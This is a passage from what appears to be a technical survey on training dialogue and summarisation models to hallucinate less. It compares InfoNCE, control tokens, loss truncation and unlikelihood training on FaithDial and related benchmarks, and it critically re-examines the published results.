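However, a negative can also be too close. If the model represents two responses almost identically, the difference $\mathbf{x}_j^- - \mathbf{x}^+$ is close to zero, and the context vector hardly moves even when $p_j$ is large. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023), a paper on contrastive training for summaries of scientific papers, hypothesizes that moderately edited negatives work best, because good and bad summaries are hard to separate when the edits are too few, and the loss has little effect when they are very drastic. The hypothesis comes from earlier experiments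 on training classifiers to detect unfaithful text.

### What the score measures

InfoNCE comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, where the aim was to learn useful representations from unlabelled data. The model had to pick out what really followed a given context from a set of $N$ candidates, the rest of which were random samples. The best possible scoring function for that task is proportional to the ratio

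$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)},$$

which is how much more likely $x$ is in this context than in general. The paper also shows that $\log N$ minus the loss is a lower limit on the mutual information between context and continuation, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

Many researchers have since used InfoNCE to estimate mutual information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator. Their correction gave accurate estimates but did not make the learned representations more useful for later tasks. They conclude that the benefit of contrastive learning comes from learning density ratios.

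The ratio is different in FaithDial, because the negatives are hallucinated responses to the same conversation instead of random samples. The best possible score now depends on

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{context, faithful})}{p(x \mid \text{context, hallucinated})}.$$

The loss rewards any feature that is more common in the faithful responses than in the hallucinated ones, and support from the source is only one such feature. Being about surfing doesn't help a response, because the hallucinated responses are about surfing too. But FaithDial's editors wrote as a bot, while the original wizards wrote as people. If "I'm a bot" occurred in 10% of the faithful responses and 0.1% of the hallucinated ones, that phrase alone would contribute a factor of 100 to the ratio, whatever the rest of the response claimed. The batch option in the released code would reward relevance to some extent, because most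 of its negatives come from other conversations.

### Making the hallucinated responses

Dziri and colleagues generated most kinds of near miss by using a program to replace entities or verbs in the source sentence, then having a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia respond to the altered version. In one FaithDial conversation, the user asks about a Madonna tour that, according to the source, began in Montreal and ended in Sydney. If the program changed Sydney to Tokyo, the model might reply that the tour ended in Tokyo. The reply would be fluent and relevant, with one factual error. Since the model learned from noisy data, it might also claim to have been at the concert.

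The response may not mention the altered part of the source, though. A reply that mentioned only Montreal would be faithful to the real source, but training would still treat it as a hallucination. It would probably score close to the faithful response and so receive a large share of the push. The paper doesn't describe any step for removing such cases.

The other negatives are Wizard of Wikipedia responses that annotators had labelled as hallucinated. These contain errors that people make, such as invented hobbies, and no model has to generate them. In the Madonna conversation, the original wizard gave the two months correctly and then asked whether the user could imagine being on the road that long. Annotators labelled this response partly hallucinated, seemingly because of the question. The edited response drops the question and gives both full dates and both cities. The paper doesn't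 specify whether partly hallucinated responses serve as negatives. If they do, this pair would train the model to ask fewer friendly questions and recite more of the source.

### Why the loss needs pairs

InfoNCE needs a response known to be faithful, so unlike control tokens and loss truncation, it can't be used on the unmodified Wizard of Wikipedia. If we used every reference as the positive example, the surfer's claim to love surfing would become $\mathbf{x}^+$, and training would pull the context vector towards it. Most of the references are hallucinated, so most updates would pull the vector towards a hallucination. Dziri and colleagues therefore used the loss only with FaithDial's responses, although they first trained one version of the model on Wizard of Wikipedia.

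Some of the original references are faithful, and a program could generate negatives for those. But the references aren't labeled for faithfulness, so finding the faithful ones would require human labels or an automatic check like those used to assign control tokens. An accurate enough classifier might work.

In its main comparison, FaithDial trains T5 on the same faithful responses with and without InfoNCE. Only the version with InfoNCE also gets the negatives, so the comparison tests the loss and the negatives together. The paper has no ablation that varies the number of negatives, replaces the near misses with random responses, or leaves out the human-labelled hallucinations, so it can't show whether a gain comes from InfoNCE itself or from training on good negatives.

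### From better vectors to better words

InfoNCE changes how a model represents whole responses, but the model writes one word at a time. Learning to separate faithful responses from hallucinated ones therefore does not necessarily improve its choice of words.

The problem is clearest for near misses. Suppose each response vector is an average of the model's outputs, one per word, and the score is a dot product. The output the model uses to choose a word depends only on the context and the words before it, so if a faithful response and its hallucinated versions are identical up to the word "Sydney", the output used to choose that word is the same in all of them. The faithful response contributes $-(1-p^+)\mathbf{c}$ to the gradient for that output, and each hallucinated one contributes $p_j\mathbf{c}$. For responses of equal length, these contributions cancel because $1-p^+$ equals the sum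 of the $p_j$.

The loss can then affect the choice of "Sydney" only indirectly, through parameters shared across positions. The model may learn to recognise "Tokyo" as wrong after reading it without becoming less likely to write it. The two summarisation studies provide some experimental evidence on whether the indirect effect is large enough.

### CLIFF: contrastive training on news summaries

Cao and Wang trained BART and PEGASUS on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Their loss compares summaries with each other instead of with the context. Each article has at least one good summary, the human reference, and usually a second that a program makes by translating the reference into German and back. For two good summaries with vectors $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$, the loss is

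$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j))}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_k))},$$

where the sum covers the other good summaries and all the bad ones. Training pulls the paraphrases together and pushes the erroneous summaries away.

The cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so every score lies between −1 and 1. This limits how much more weight a hard negative can have than an easy one. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so the largest possible ratio of their weights is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, the same as for the scores of 2 and 0 in the earlier example. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 give a ratio of only 1.5.

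The study compared several ways of making bad summaries. The table shows them applied to a reference summary about a rare short-eared owl that was found emaciated in Flintshire and is recuperating well.

| Method | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace a name with another of the same type from the article | The owl was in Bettisfield |
| Filling in a name | Delete a name and let BART fill the gap without seeing the article | It was in a field in South Yorkshire |
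| Filling in a relation | Delete two linked phrases and let BART fill both gaps | It was dead, in London, and recuperating well |
| Regeneration | Give a summariser the article and the start of the reference, and let it write the rest | It was in Nottinghamshire and is now at a wildlife centre |
| Low-confidence output | Keep a model's own summary if it gave a low probability to a name or number | An injured golden owl was in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

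For the gap-filling and regeneration methods, a program keeps only results that introduce a new name or relation. FaithDial's description includes no such check. The last method is based on an analysis of 600 model-written summaries, in which invented names and numbers tended to have low probabilities. BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of an invented "Manchester City" and 0.92 to "Wayne", the footballer Rooney's first name, which was correct but missing from the article. Loss truncation relies on a similar signal in human references, while this method uses it to find errors in the model's own writing.

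The gains on automatic metrics were small. With low-confidence negatives, BART's XSum summaries rose from 33.09 to 33.35 on QuestEval, a question-based measure of factual consistency, and from 23.9 to 25.5 on FactCC. Their overlap with the references fell from 37.1 to 36.2. The human comparison is stronger evidence for the method. Three people compared summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those of a BART model trained on log loss alone. The table gives the percentage of summaries they rated better or worse; the rest were ties.

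| Dataset and negatives | More factual | Less factual | More informative | Less informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, low-confidence output | 31.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| XSum, other summaries in the batch | 21.7 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, low-confidence output | 20.0 | 2.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, other summaries in the batch | 20.7 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 8.0 |

On XSum, realistic errors worked clearly better than summaries of unrelated articles, as the argument about near misses predicts. On CNN/DailyMail, the choice made almost no difference. XSum summaries became slightly less informative on balance, while CNN/DailyMail summaries became more informative.

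These results ease the worry about vectors and words. Cao and Wang also tried unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of each word in a bad summary. With the same negatives, the vector-based loss scored higher on QuestEval than unlikelihood training in 12 of 14 comparisons using BART and 11 of 14 using PEGASUS. Models trained with the vector-based loss also replaced wrong names and numbers with correct ones more often.

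Passing the vectors through a small extra network before scoring usually raised QuestEval slightly, by up to 0.3 points. Models without this network produced more nonsensical and repetitive text. The network may help because it can separate the vectors without distorting the outputs that the model uses for writing.

### CONFIT: summaries of conversations

*CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar loss to dialogue summaries, where models often confuse who said or did what. Two of its five methods for making negatives randomly swap nouns or verbs within the reference summary. The other three change the dialogue and use a model to summarise the result, much as FaithDial does with its sources. These changes are hiding numbers and years, deleting 30% of the sentences, or replacing mentions of people and things with words predicted by BART.

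Random swaps vary in how hard they are to detect. In one reference, Hannah needs Betty's number but Amanda doesn't have it. Swapping "Hannah" and "Amanda" produces a plausible mistake, but swapping "Hannah" and "number" produces "number needs Betty's Hannah", which a model can reject without looking at the dialogue.

Seven volunteers, most of them from the research team, rated summaries of 100 chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset without knowing which model had written each summary. They rated faithfulness from 1 to 10. The other columns give the percentage of summaries with each kind of error, before and after the new training.

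| Model | Faithfulness | Wrong person | Missing information | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.54 → 7.25 | 37 → 17 | 55 → 44 | 10 → 6 |
| PEGASUS | 6.26 → 6.77 | 25 → 18 | 56 → 50 | 4 → 7 |
| T5 | 5.42 → 6.92 | 46 → 13 | 63 → 48 | 2 → 7 |

The summaries became more faithful without leaving more out. But we can't attribute these results to the contrastive loss alone, because the method adds a second loss that trains the model to identify whether two words or utterances come from the same speaker. Tang and colleagues suggest that this second loss explains the large fall in errors about people, but they report no test of either loss by itself. Swapping nouns should also have reduced errors about objects, but those errors rose for two of the three models. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the rise.

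On AMI, a set of meeting transcripts, faithfulness ratings rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points, but with only 20 meetings, the changes in particular errors were inconsistent. BARTScore, an automatic measure, fell for all three models.

### Whether the loss discourages copying

Unlike control tokens, InfoNCE does not directly reward overlap with the source. Its positive examples in FaithDial are mostly human paraphrases, but training on FaithDial with log loss alone uses the same examples, so any further effect of InfoNCE must come from contrasting them with the negative examples.

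The generated negatives could discourage copying. A model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia tends to copy, so when given an altered source, it may repeat long stretches of that source with one wrong name. If such responses are common among the negatives, a long copied span becomes evidence against a response. Human-labelled hallucinations may instead encourage copying, because they include small talk, which shares few words with any source. The net effect seems to have been favourable in FaithDial, where human raters gave T5 an average of 2.92 for abstractiveness with InfoNCE and 2.43 without it.

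*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes a related experiment on summaries of scientific papers, which deliberately paired copied positives with reworded negatives. The gain was 0.131, almost the same as the average of 0.133 across all the ways of choosing pairs, even though faithfulness metrics favour copying. The study suggests that copied negatives may be preferable, because models are more likely to generate copied summaries. Such negatives would be harder in terms of the gradient.

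Neither summarisation study measured how much its summaries copied from the source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) found in *Faithful or Extractive?* that among models trained on Gigaword, those that copied more of the article also tended to score higher on every faithfulness metric they examined. Some of the gains from CLIFF and CONFIT could therefore come from staying closer to the source's wording.

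## The three methods compared on one model and dataset

When Dziri and colleagues introduced FaithDial, they tested control tokens, loss truncation and InfoNCE on the same model, T5. They trained some copies of T5 on the original Wizard of Wikipedia responses and others on FaithDial's edited ones. Every copy then replied to 200 turns from FaithDial's test conversations, and three people rated each reply. The quality scores run from 1 to 4 and cover only faithful replies.

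| Training data | Method | Hallucinated (%) | Cooperativeness | Abstractiveness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Log loss only | 55.8 | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Control tokens | 44.2 | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Truncation | 42.5 | 2.87 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| FaithDial | Log loss only | 23.2 | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| FaithDial | Control tokens | 20.8 | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
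| FaithDial | Truncation | 24.2 | 3.59 | 2.42 | 2.03 |
| FaithDial | InfoNCE | 19.9 | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |
| Both in turn | Log loss only | 20.9 | 3.59 | 2.44 | 2.37 |

InfoNCE has no row for Wizard of Wikipedia because the method needs responses known to be faithful. The last row is for T5 trained first on Wizard of Wikipedia and then on FaithDial.

### Cleaner data and different losses

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss. With log loss alone, switching to FaithDial cut hallucination by 32.6 points, although FaithDial is about a third the size of the original data. No method trained on the original data cut hallucination by more than 13.3 points. The cleaner data also raised cooperativeness by 0.66. The test conversations probably favour the models trained on FaithDial, since the same editors wrote both, but a later test on unedited conversations still found a gap of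 24 points.

Control tokens lowered cooperativeness by 1.00 on Wizard of Wikipedia and by 1.08 on FaithDial, and lowered abstractiveness by about as much. Hallucination fell by 11.6 points on Wizard of Wikipedia but by only 2.4 on FaithDial, and the smaller drop could easily be chance. Nearly all of FaithDial's references are already faithful, so the tag for high word overlap mostly separates copied references from reworded ones, and a model that always receives this tag learns to copy. The tag against first-person words also suits FaithDial poorly, because admissions such as "I don't know" contain them.

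This drop in cooperativeness is closer to the large drop in the origins study than to the small fall in relevance that Rashkin and colleagues measured. But several of the same researchers ran both of the less favourable tests, using their own implementation of the method.

Loss truncation reduced hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia about as much as control tokens did, but it lowered cooperativeness and abstractiveness far less, by a tenth of a point or less each. This is better than one would expect if the faithful references had the highest losses.

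In *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts*, Cha and Lee (2024) compared the probabilities that 24 pretrained models gave to faithful and hallucinated texts from six datasets, including FaithDial. The probabilities differed significantly in about nine out of ten cases, and were generally lower for the hallucinated texts. The gap widened when GPT-2 was trained further on Wizard of Wikipedia.

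Loss still separates hallucinated references from faithful ones poorly. For encoder-decoder models like T5, the average gap was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means a single cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Skipping high-loss examples would remove hallucinated references at a higher rate than faithful ones, but it would remove many of both. Models wrote the texts in five of the six datasets, so human-written references may behave somewhat differently.

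On FaithDial, truncation did not reduce hallucination (24.2%, compared with 23.2% for log loss), and engagingness fell from 2.33 to 2.03. When few references are faulty, the ones with the highest losses are likely to be unusual rather than wrong, and skipping them may make a model duller. Dziri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

InfoNCE had the best score on every measure. Compared with log loss on the same data, it lowered hallucination by 3.3 points and raised cooperativeness by 0.16, abstractiveness by 0.49 and engagingness by 0.27.

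### Which differences are larger than chance

With 200 replies per model, the difference between two hallucination rates near 20% has a standard error of about four points, and InfoNCE's rate is only 3.3 points lower than log loss's. Dziri and colleagues nevertheless mark every other hallucination rate in the table as significantly worse than InfoNCE's. This includes the 20.8% for control tokens, which differs from InfoNCE's rate by about two replies out of 200, and it is hard to see how any standard test could find that difference significant.

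The significance marks for the quality scores are more plausible. InfoNCE's advantage over log loss on FaithDial is significant for abstractiveness but not for cooperativeness or engagingness. The ratings are therefore good evidence that InfoNCE led to more rewording with no visible loss of faithfulness or cooperativeness, but only weak evidence that it made T5 more faithful. Training on both datasets in turn, with log loss alone, reduced hallucination to 20.9%, almost the same as InfoNCE, but left abstractiveness at 2.44.

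Cha and Lee provide a partial check on the other two methods. They trained T5-small (about 60 million parameters) five times with each method and scored the replies with Q², the question-based measure of faithfulness. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the average scores were 69.5 for log loss, 71.7 for control tokens and 74.6 for truncation. Repeated runs typically differed by one or two points. On FaithDial, the averages were 84.4, 84.1 and 84.8. These scores match the human result that truncation helps on noisy data and does little on clean data.

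However, a second automatic measure, SummaC, rose from 17.6 to 30.6 with truncation on FaithDial, so the two measures give conflicting results on clean data. Cha and Lee did not test InfoNCE or collect human ratings, and they took their control-token code from the FaithDial project.

### Quality scores for different shares of the replies

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the quality averages cover about 42% of replies for log loss and about 55% for control tokens. Control tokens might look uncooperative simply because they turn some hallucinated replies into dull but faithful ones, which then count towards the average.

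This can't explain the whole drop. Suppose that the original 42% kept their average of 2.97 and that the additional 13% all received the minimum score of 1. The average would be

$$\frac{42 \times 2.97 + 13 \times 1}{55} \approx 2.50,$$

well above the published 1.97. The tokens must also have made some replies less cooperative that would have been faithful anyway. For truncation, by contrast, the effect could account for everything. Its average covers about 56% of replies, and if the newly faithful ones scored about 2.6, that alone would lower the average from 2.97 to 2.87.

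InfoNCE's gain in abstractiveness also passes the same check. Its average covers about 79% of replies, compared with 75% for log loss on FaithDial. Even if the extra 4% of replies had all scored the maximum of 4, they would have raised the average only from 2.43 to 2.51, and the published figure is 2.92.

Perhaps raters were able to give a zero, which would explain the impossible abstractiveness score of 0.92 for control tokens. Comparisons between models would still hold, and so would the argument about control tokens, since replacing the 1 in the calculation above with 0 gives 2.27. Counting hallucinated replies as zeros can't explain the score, because the log-loss model's average cooperativeness on Wizard of Wikipedia could then have been at most $4 \times 0.42 = 1.68$, and the published average is 2.97.

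Dziri and colleagues state that 77.4% of InfoNCE's replies were faithful, but a hallucination rate of 19.9% leaves 80.1%. The difference probably consists of replies that raters could not understand in isolation. Raters could understand 97.2% of InfoNCE's replies, and 97.2 − 19.9 = 77.3, which matches the stated figure apart from rounding. The same subtraction gives faithfulness rates of 75.9% for control tokens, 71.2% for log loss and 70.0% for truncation, all trained on FaithDial.

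Human raters can also be too lenient. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared people's overall faithfulness labels with their judgements of each sentence on four benchmarks. By a strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole response unfaithful, but the overall labels often followed the average of the sentence judgements. A FaithDial reply may contain sympathy, a fact and a question, so raters may have accepted some replies with one small invented detail, and so the real hallucination rates could be higher than the published ones.

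### Automatic scores

The automatic measures cover the whole FaithDial test set. A lower critic score is better, and word overlap is the F1 score against the source.

| Training data | Method | Critic | Q² | Word overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Log loss only | 46.5 | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Control tokens | 45.2 | 76.2 | 65.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Truncation | 41.4 | 79.4 | 65.0 |
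| FaithDial | Log loss only | 4.3 | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| FaithDial | Control tokens | 5.7 | 81.5 | 62.2 |
| FaithDial | Truncation | 4.0 | 80.2 | 59.1 |
| FaithDial | InfoNCE | 1.4 | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| Both in turn | Log loss only | 2.0 | 80.1 | 57.5 |
| Both in turn | Control tokens | 4.5 | 83.5 | 64.6 |
| Both in turn | Truncation | 4.0 | 79.1 | 58.9 |
| Both in turn | InfoNCE | 1.4 | 79.8 | 57.1 |

Cleaner data helped GPT-2 and DoHA as well as T5. The critic's score fell from 60.1% to 5.8% for GPT-2 and from 53.2% to 4.9% for DoHA. Word overlap supports the human ratings of abstractiveness. Among the models trained only on FaithDial, it is lowest for InfoNCE and highest for control tokens.

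The critic flags 1.4% of InfoNCE's responses as hallucinated, while human raters found 19.9%. It underestimates hallucination even in FaithDial's own references. *CHARP* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo et al., 2024) reports that the critic flags 0.4% of them, while human judges had found 5.6% of a sample hallucinated.

InfoNCE also has a built-in advantage on this measure because it trains T5 on much the same contrast between edited and hallucinated responses that the critic learned. If the critic relies partly on style, InfoNCE can lower the score by teaching T5 the style of the edited responses.

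The methods rank differently on the critic's scores than in the human ratings. Among the models trained on FaithDial, control tokens rank last on the critic's scores, second in the human ratings and first on Q². Part of this difference may be chance, because the rates from the human raters are so close together.

Starting from a better model can lower the critic score without a special loss. Ghaddar and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained on instructions, on FaithDial with log loss alone, and the critic flagged 0.3% of its replies. Some of this improvement may come from their use of beam search, since Dziri and colleagues had used top-p sampling.

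### Questions that the source can't answer

Dziri and colleagues tested whether models learn to admit ignorance as FaithDial's editors did. They selected 200 unanswerable questions from the test set and had three people judge whether each reply was appropriate. T5 with InfoNCE, trained on FaithDial, replied appropriately to 83.2% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for T5 with truncation, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. When a user asked whether it had considered being a paramedic, the truncation model replied that it was a nurse and that hospital work was tiring. The InfoNCE model replied that it was a bot and then described what paramedics do.

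These two models differ in both data and loss, so the test can't show how much InfoNCE contributed. The data may well explain most of the gap, since FaithDial is full of such admissions. In another published example, a user who designs video games asks whether the other speaker plays any. T5 with control tokens, trained on FaithDial, replies that it is a bot and doesn't play. When trained on Wizard of Wikipedia instead, it says it has always wanted to be an artist. A score for log loss on FaithDial would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the data, but Dziri and colleagues do not report one.

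Automatic measures are a poor substitute for human judges on this test. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS, a faithfulness metric that uses a language model, to 20 replies to questions that the supplied text only partly answers. All 20 scored below perfect, including five that a human labeller had judged free of unsupported claims. This is partly because RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

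### Conversations from other datasets

In the published version of the paper, Dziri and colleagues also report human ratings on three other sets of conversations. Each pair of rows compares T5 trained on the matching dataset with T5 trained on FaithDial. Both models were trained with log loss only, so the comparison tests the training data, not the three methods.

| Test conversations | Training data | Hallucinated (%) | Cooperativeness | Abstractiveness | Engagingness |
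|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 71.4 | 3.53 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| TopicalChat | FaithDial | 41.0 | 3.07 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4 | 3.43 | 2.51 | 1.57 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 48.4 | 3.29 | 3.23 | 2.14 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0 | 2.96 | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 24.2 | 3.54 | 2.67 | 2.78 |

Training on FaithDial reduced hallucination by 20 to 30 points on all three datasets. However, cooperativeness fell by 0.46 on TopicalChat and 0.14 on CMU-DoG, and the paper marks both falls as significant.

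One likely reason is that speakers in these two datasets often chat as equals, while FaithDial's bot mainly supplies information. In an example from CMU-DoG, two people are discussing *Mean Girls*, and one mentions the book it is based on. T5 trained on FaithDial replies, "It's also a comedy film. It's a 2004 film, directed by Mark Waters." The reply is faithful but ignores the book. T5 trained on CMU-DoG says the film is really good and predicts it will win an Oscar. This reply is friendlier but entirely unsupported.

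The fall in average quality score on TopicalChat may also reflect uneven coverage, since the average of 3.53 covers at most 29% of replies and the average of 3.07 covers at most 59%. If the newly faithful replies averaged about 2.6, they would account for the whole fall. A user who received every reply, including the hallucinated ones, might not find the model trained on FaithDial less cooperative.

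Engagingness appears to be the least stable of the ratings. T5 trained on FaithDial scored 2.33 on FaithDial's conversations and 2.78 on their original versions, a larger difference than InfoNCE's 0.27 lead over log loss. The paper's text also reports lower engagingness on both TopicalChat and CMU-DoG after training on FaithDial, but its table shows a significant rise on CMU-DoG.

The critic errs in opposite directions on two datasets, so no single correction would fix its scores. For T5 trained on FaithDial, it was too strict on TopicalChat, where it flagged 59.3% of replies as hallucinated and raters flagged 41.0%, and too lenient on CMU-DoG, where it flagged 21.8% and raters flagged 48.4%.

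### Whether the models follow the conversation

A model can do well on FaithDial by paraphrasing the source and making little use of what the user said, because a person has already chosen a suitable source for each reply. Ghaddar and colleagues tested this by removing the conversation history. They used a version of GODEL, a relative of T5 with further training on dialogue, that they had trained on FaithDial.

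The critic flagged 0.3% of GODEL's replies when the model was given the full dialogue history, and none when it was given no history. Removing the history also made the replies more similar to the source, while their score for overlap with the human references fell only from 15.5 to 13.1. The critic's only inputs are the source and the reply, so it can't flag a reply for ignoring the user.

Ghaddar and colleagues then built CHARP, a set of 2,160 test examples based on FaithDial in which each source contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. Half of the examples are hard, because the model has to remember an earlier turn. In one of these, a user mentions a sister who is a baker in France, and later asks which other country would offer her good opportunities. The source gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany, so a good reply suggests Germany. The other half are easy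 versions, in which the last question repeats the necessary detail.

Human annotators sorted the replies into types. The first three models in the table were trained on FaithDial with log loss. The other three, including Mistral's open model Mixtral, were given only three examples in their instructions. All columns are percentages, and the last three are for the hard examples.

| Model | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Repeats the whole source or the irrelevant part | Unsupported additions or other serious errors | Flagged by critic |
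|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, trained | 23 | 10 | 69 | 0 | 1.9 |
| GODEL, trained | 21 | 13 | 67 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 36 | 27 | 54 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, three examples | 26 | 13 | 9 | 69 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral, three examples | 71 | 64 | 9 | 18 | 16.3 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 66 | 56 | 7 | 25 | 22.8 |

The trained models almost never invented anything, but they replied correctly to at most 27% of the hard examples. Most of their other replies repeated the source without selecting the part that the user needed. The FaithDial ratings could hardly reveal this failure of cooperativeness, because FaithDial's sources seldom contain a distracting fact.

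The evidence is mixed for Ghaddar and colleagues' conclusion that training on FaithDial makes models ignore the conversation history. The trained models also did badly on the easy examples, where the last question contains everything they need, and Ghaddar and colleagues themselves treat poor results there as a sign that the task has changed. The trained models scored 8 to 13 points lower on hard examples than on easy ones, and the others scored 7 to 13 points lower, so the trained models don't seem to have much more trouble with earlier turns in particular. Training also raised Llama 2's share of correct replies, from 13% to 27% on the hard examples. The table is better evidence that the models learned to repeat a whole source, whatever the question.

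The critic does badly on CHARP's human-written replies, flagging 16.0% of them. Some of these flags follow from the definition of faithfulness. For example, the suggestion that the sister could move to Germany depends on the conversation as well as the source, but the critic's input doesn't include the conversation. Ghaddar and colleagues also blame the critic's reliance on wording shared with the source, since their annotators noticed that Mixtral and ChatGPT often paraphrased the source.

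Ghaddar and colleagues copied the InfoNCE results from the FaithDial paper and ran none of the three methods on CHARP. InfoNCE may not help with this problem, since it does little to reward relevance. Control tokens that favour overlap with the source would probably make the problem worse.

### Results from larger models

Large models that were not trained on FaithDial score very badly with its critic. On ordinary FaithDial conversations, the critic flagged 72.9% of replies from Llama 2 given three examples, 55.2% from ChatGPT and 29.1% from Mixtral. Yang and colleagues report a critic score of 28.5 for Llama 2. If that is the percentage of replies the critic accepted, it flagged 71.5%, which is close to the 72.9% above.

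The trade-off seen with control tokens, between faithfulness to the source and fit with the conversation, also appears in large models. Yang and colleagues tested context-aware decoding, which needs no training and raises the probability of words that the source makes more likely. With this method, Llama 2's critic score rose from 28.5 to 32.1 and its score from their second judge rose from 86.9 to 90.4, but an automatic score for coherence with the conversation fell from 57.3 to 52.8.

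Newer judges can change how large an improvement appears. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* describes a change to the weights of Dream, a seven-billion-parameter model that fills in a whole reply over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The change weakens patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany hallucination. After the change, the share of replies to FaithDial conversations flagged by the critic fell 18 points, from 92% to 74%, while the share flagged by a judge based on Claude fell 43 points, from 93% to 50%. Over the full test set, the critic's figure fell by only 10.5 points, from 85.9% to 75.4%.

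Some grounded dialogue models now have hallucination rates of zero on automatic measures, which should be read with the same caution as InfoNCE's 1.4%. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) trained several models to cite the passages behind their replies. On an automatic entailment check, hallucination fell to 0.0% for two sizes of Flan-T5 and from 7.8% to 1.4% for the larger Mistral-7B. A one-billion-parameter Llama model also avoided hallucination, but it did so by giving noncommittal replies with hardly any specific claims, and it didn't cite its sources.

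## Contrastive losses on response probabilities, up to preference optimisation

InfoNCE, as Dziri and colleagues used it for FaithDial, compares vectors that represent whole responses, so it affects a model's choice of words only indirectly. Other contrastive losses act directly on word probabilities. The simplest, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of each word in a bad text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers now use to keep large models faithful to supplied texts, compares the probability of a good response with that of a bad one. Its formula is InfoNCE with one negative example and a different score.

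### Unlikelihood training

One could train against a bad response by reversing the sign of the log loss. But the logarithm of a probability can fall forever, so the model would go on adjusting itself to avoid responses that it already never produces. Unlikelihood training uses a penalty that fades out instead. Researchers first used it against repetitive text, and Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended it to other faults in dialogue. Their formula is

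$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{y_c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \beta(y_c)\,\log\bigl(1-p(y_c \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of unwanted tokens at position $t$, $x$ is the context and $\beta$ sets how heavily each token counts. With $\beta=1$, an unwanted token costs 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5, and only 0.01 at 0.01. The full loss adds a multiple of this penalty to the ordinary log loss on good text, from which the model still learns what to write.

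To reduce contradictions, Li, Roller and colleagues used pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailing, neutral or contradictory. They trained the model with log loss on the entailing and neutral replies, and with the unlikelihood penalty on every token of the contradictory ones. In the test, the model scored a contradictory and a non-contradictory reply to the same statement. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model gave the non-contradictory reply the higher probability.

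| Reply compared with the contradiction | Log loss only | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, from the same conversation | 72 | 96 |
| Entailed, matched by labelled facts | 41 | 85 |
| Neutral | 18 | 78 |

The model trained on log loss usually ranked contradictions above neutral replies, probably because contradictions reuse so many of the statement's words. Unlikelihood training reversed this ranking with little effect on ordinary conversation. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, rose from 12.5 to 248.9 on contradictions but only from 11.4 to 11.9 on normal dialogue.

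The model also learned to take the statement into account. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when they had said they did. These tests only score sentences that someone else wrote, so they don't measure how often the model contradicts itself in its own replies. The gains were also smaller when the input was a whole conversation. In that setting, the model ranked the neutral reply higher in 69.8% of cases, up from 36.8%.

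### Unlikelihood against copying

The same penalty can discourage copying. The model writes a reply, and every token that belongs to a run of words already in the context goes into the unwanted set. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 44.1% of the word runs in the ordinary model's replies came from the context, compared with 16.0% in human replies. The penalty lowered the model's figure to 22.9%. Overlap with the human replies fell slightly, from 0.368 to 0.346, and the model repeated itself more within a reply.

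Li, Roller and colleagues didn't measure whether the replies stayed faithful. The penalty doesn't distinguish supported phrases from unsupported ones, so a model could reduce it by rewording the source or by inventing something. The human rate of copying is also a poor target, since most human replies in this dataset contain hallucinations. A model that copies less may have become more like those replies in how often it hallucinates as well as in how often it copies.

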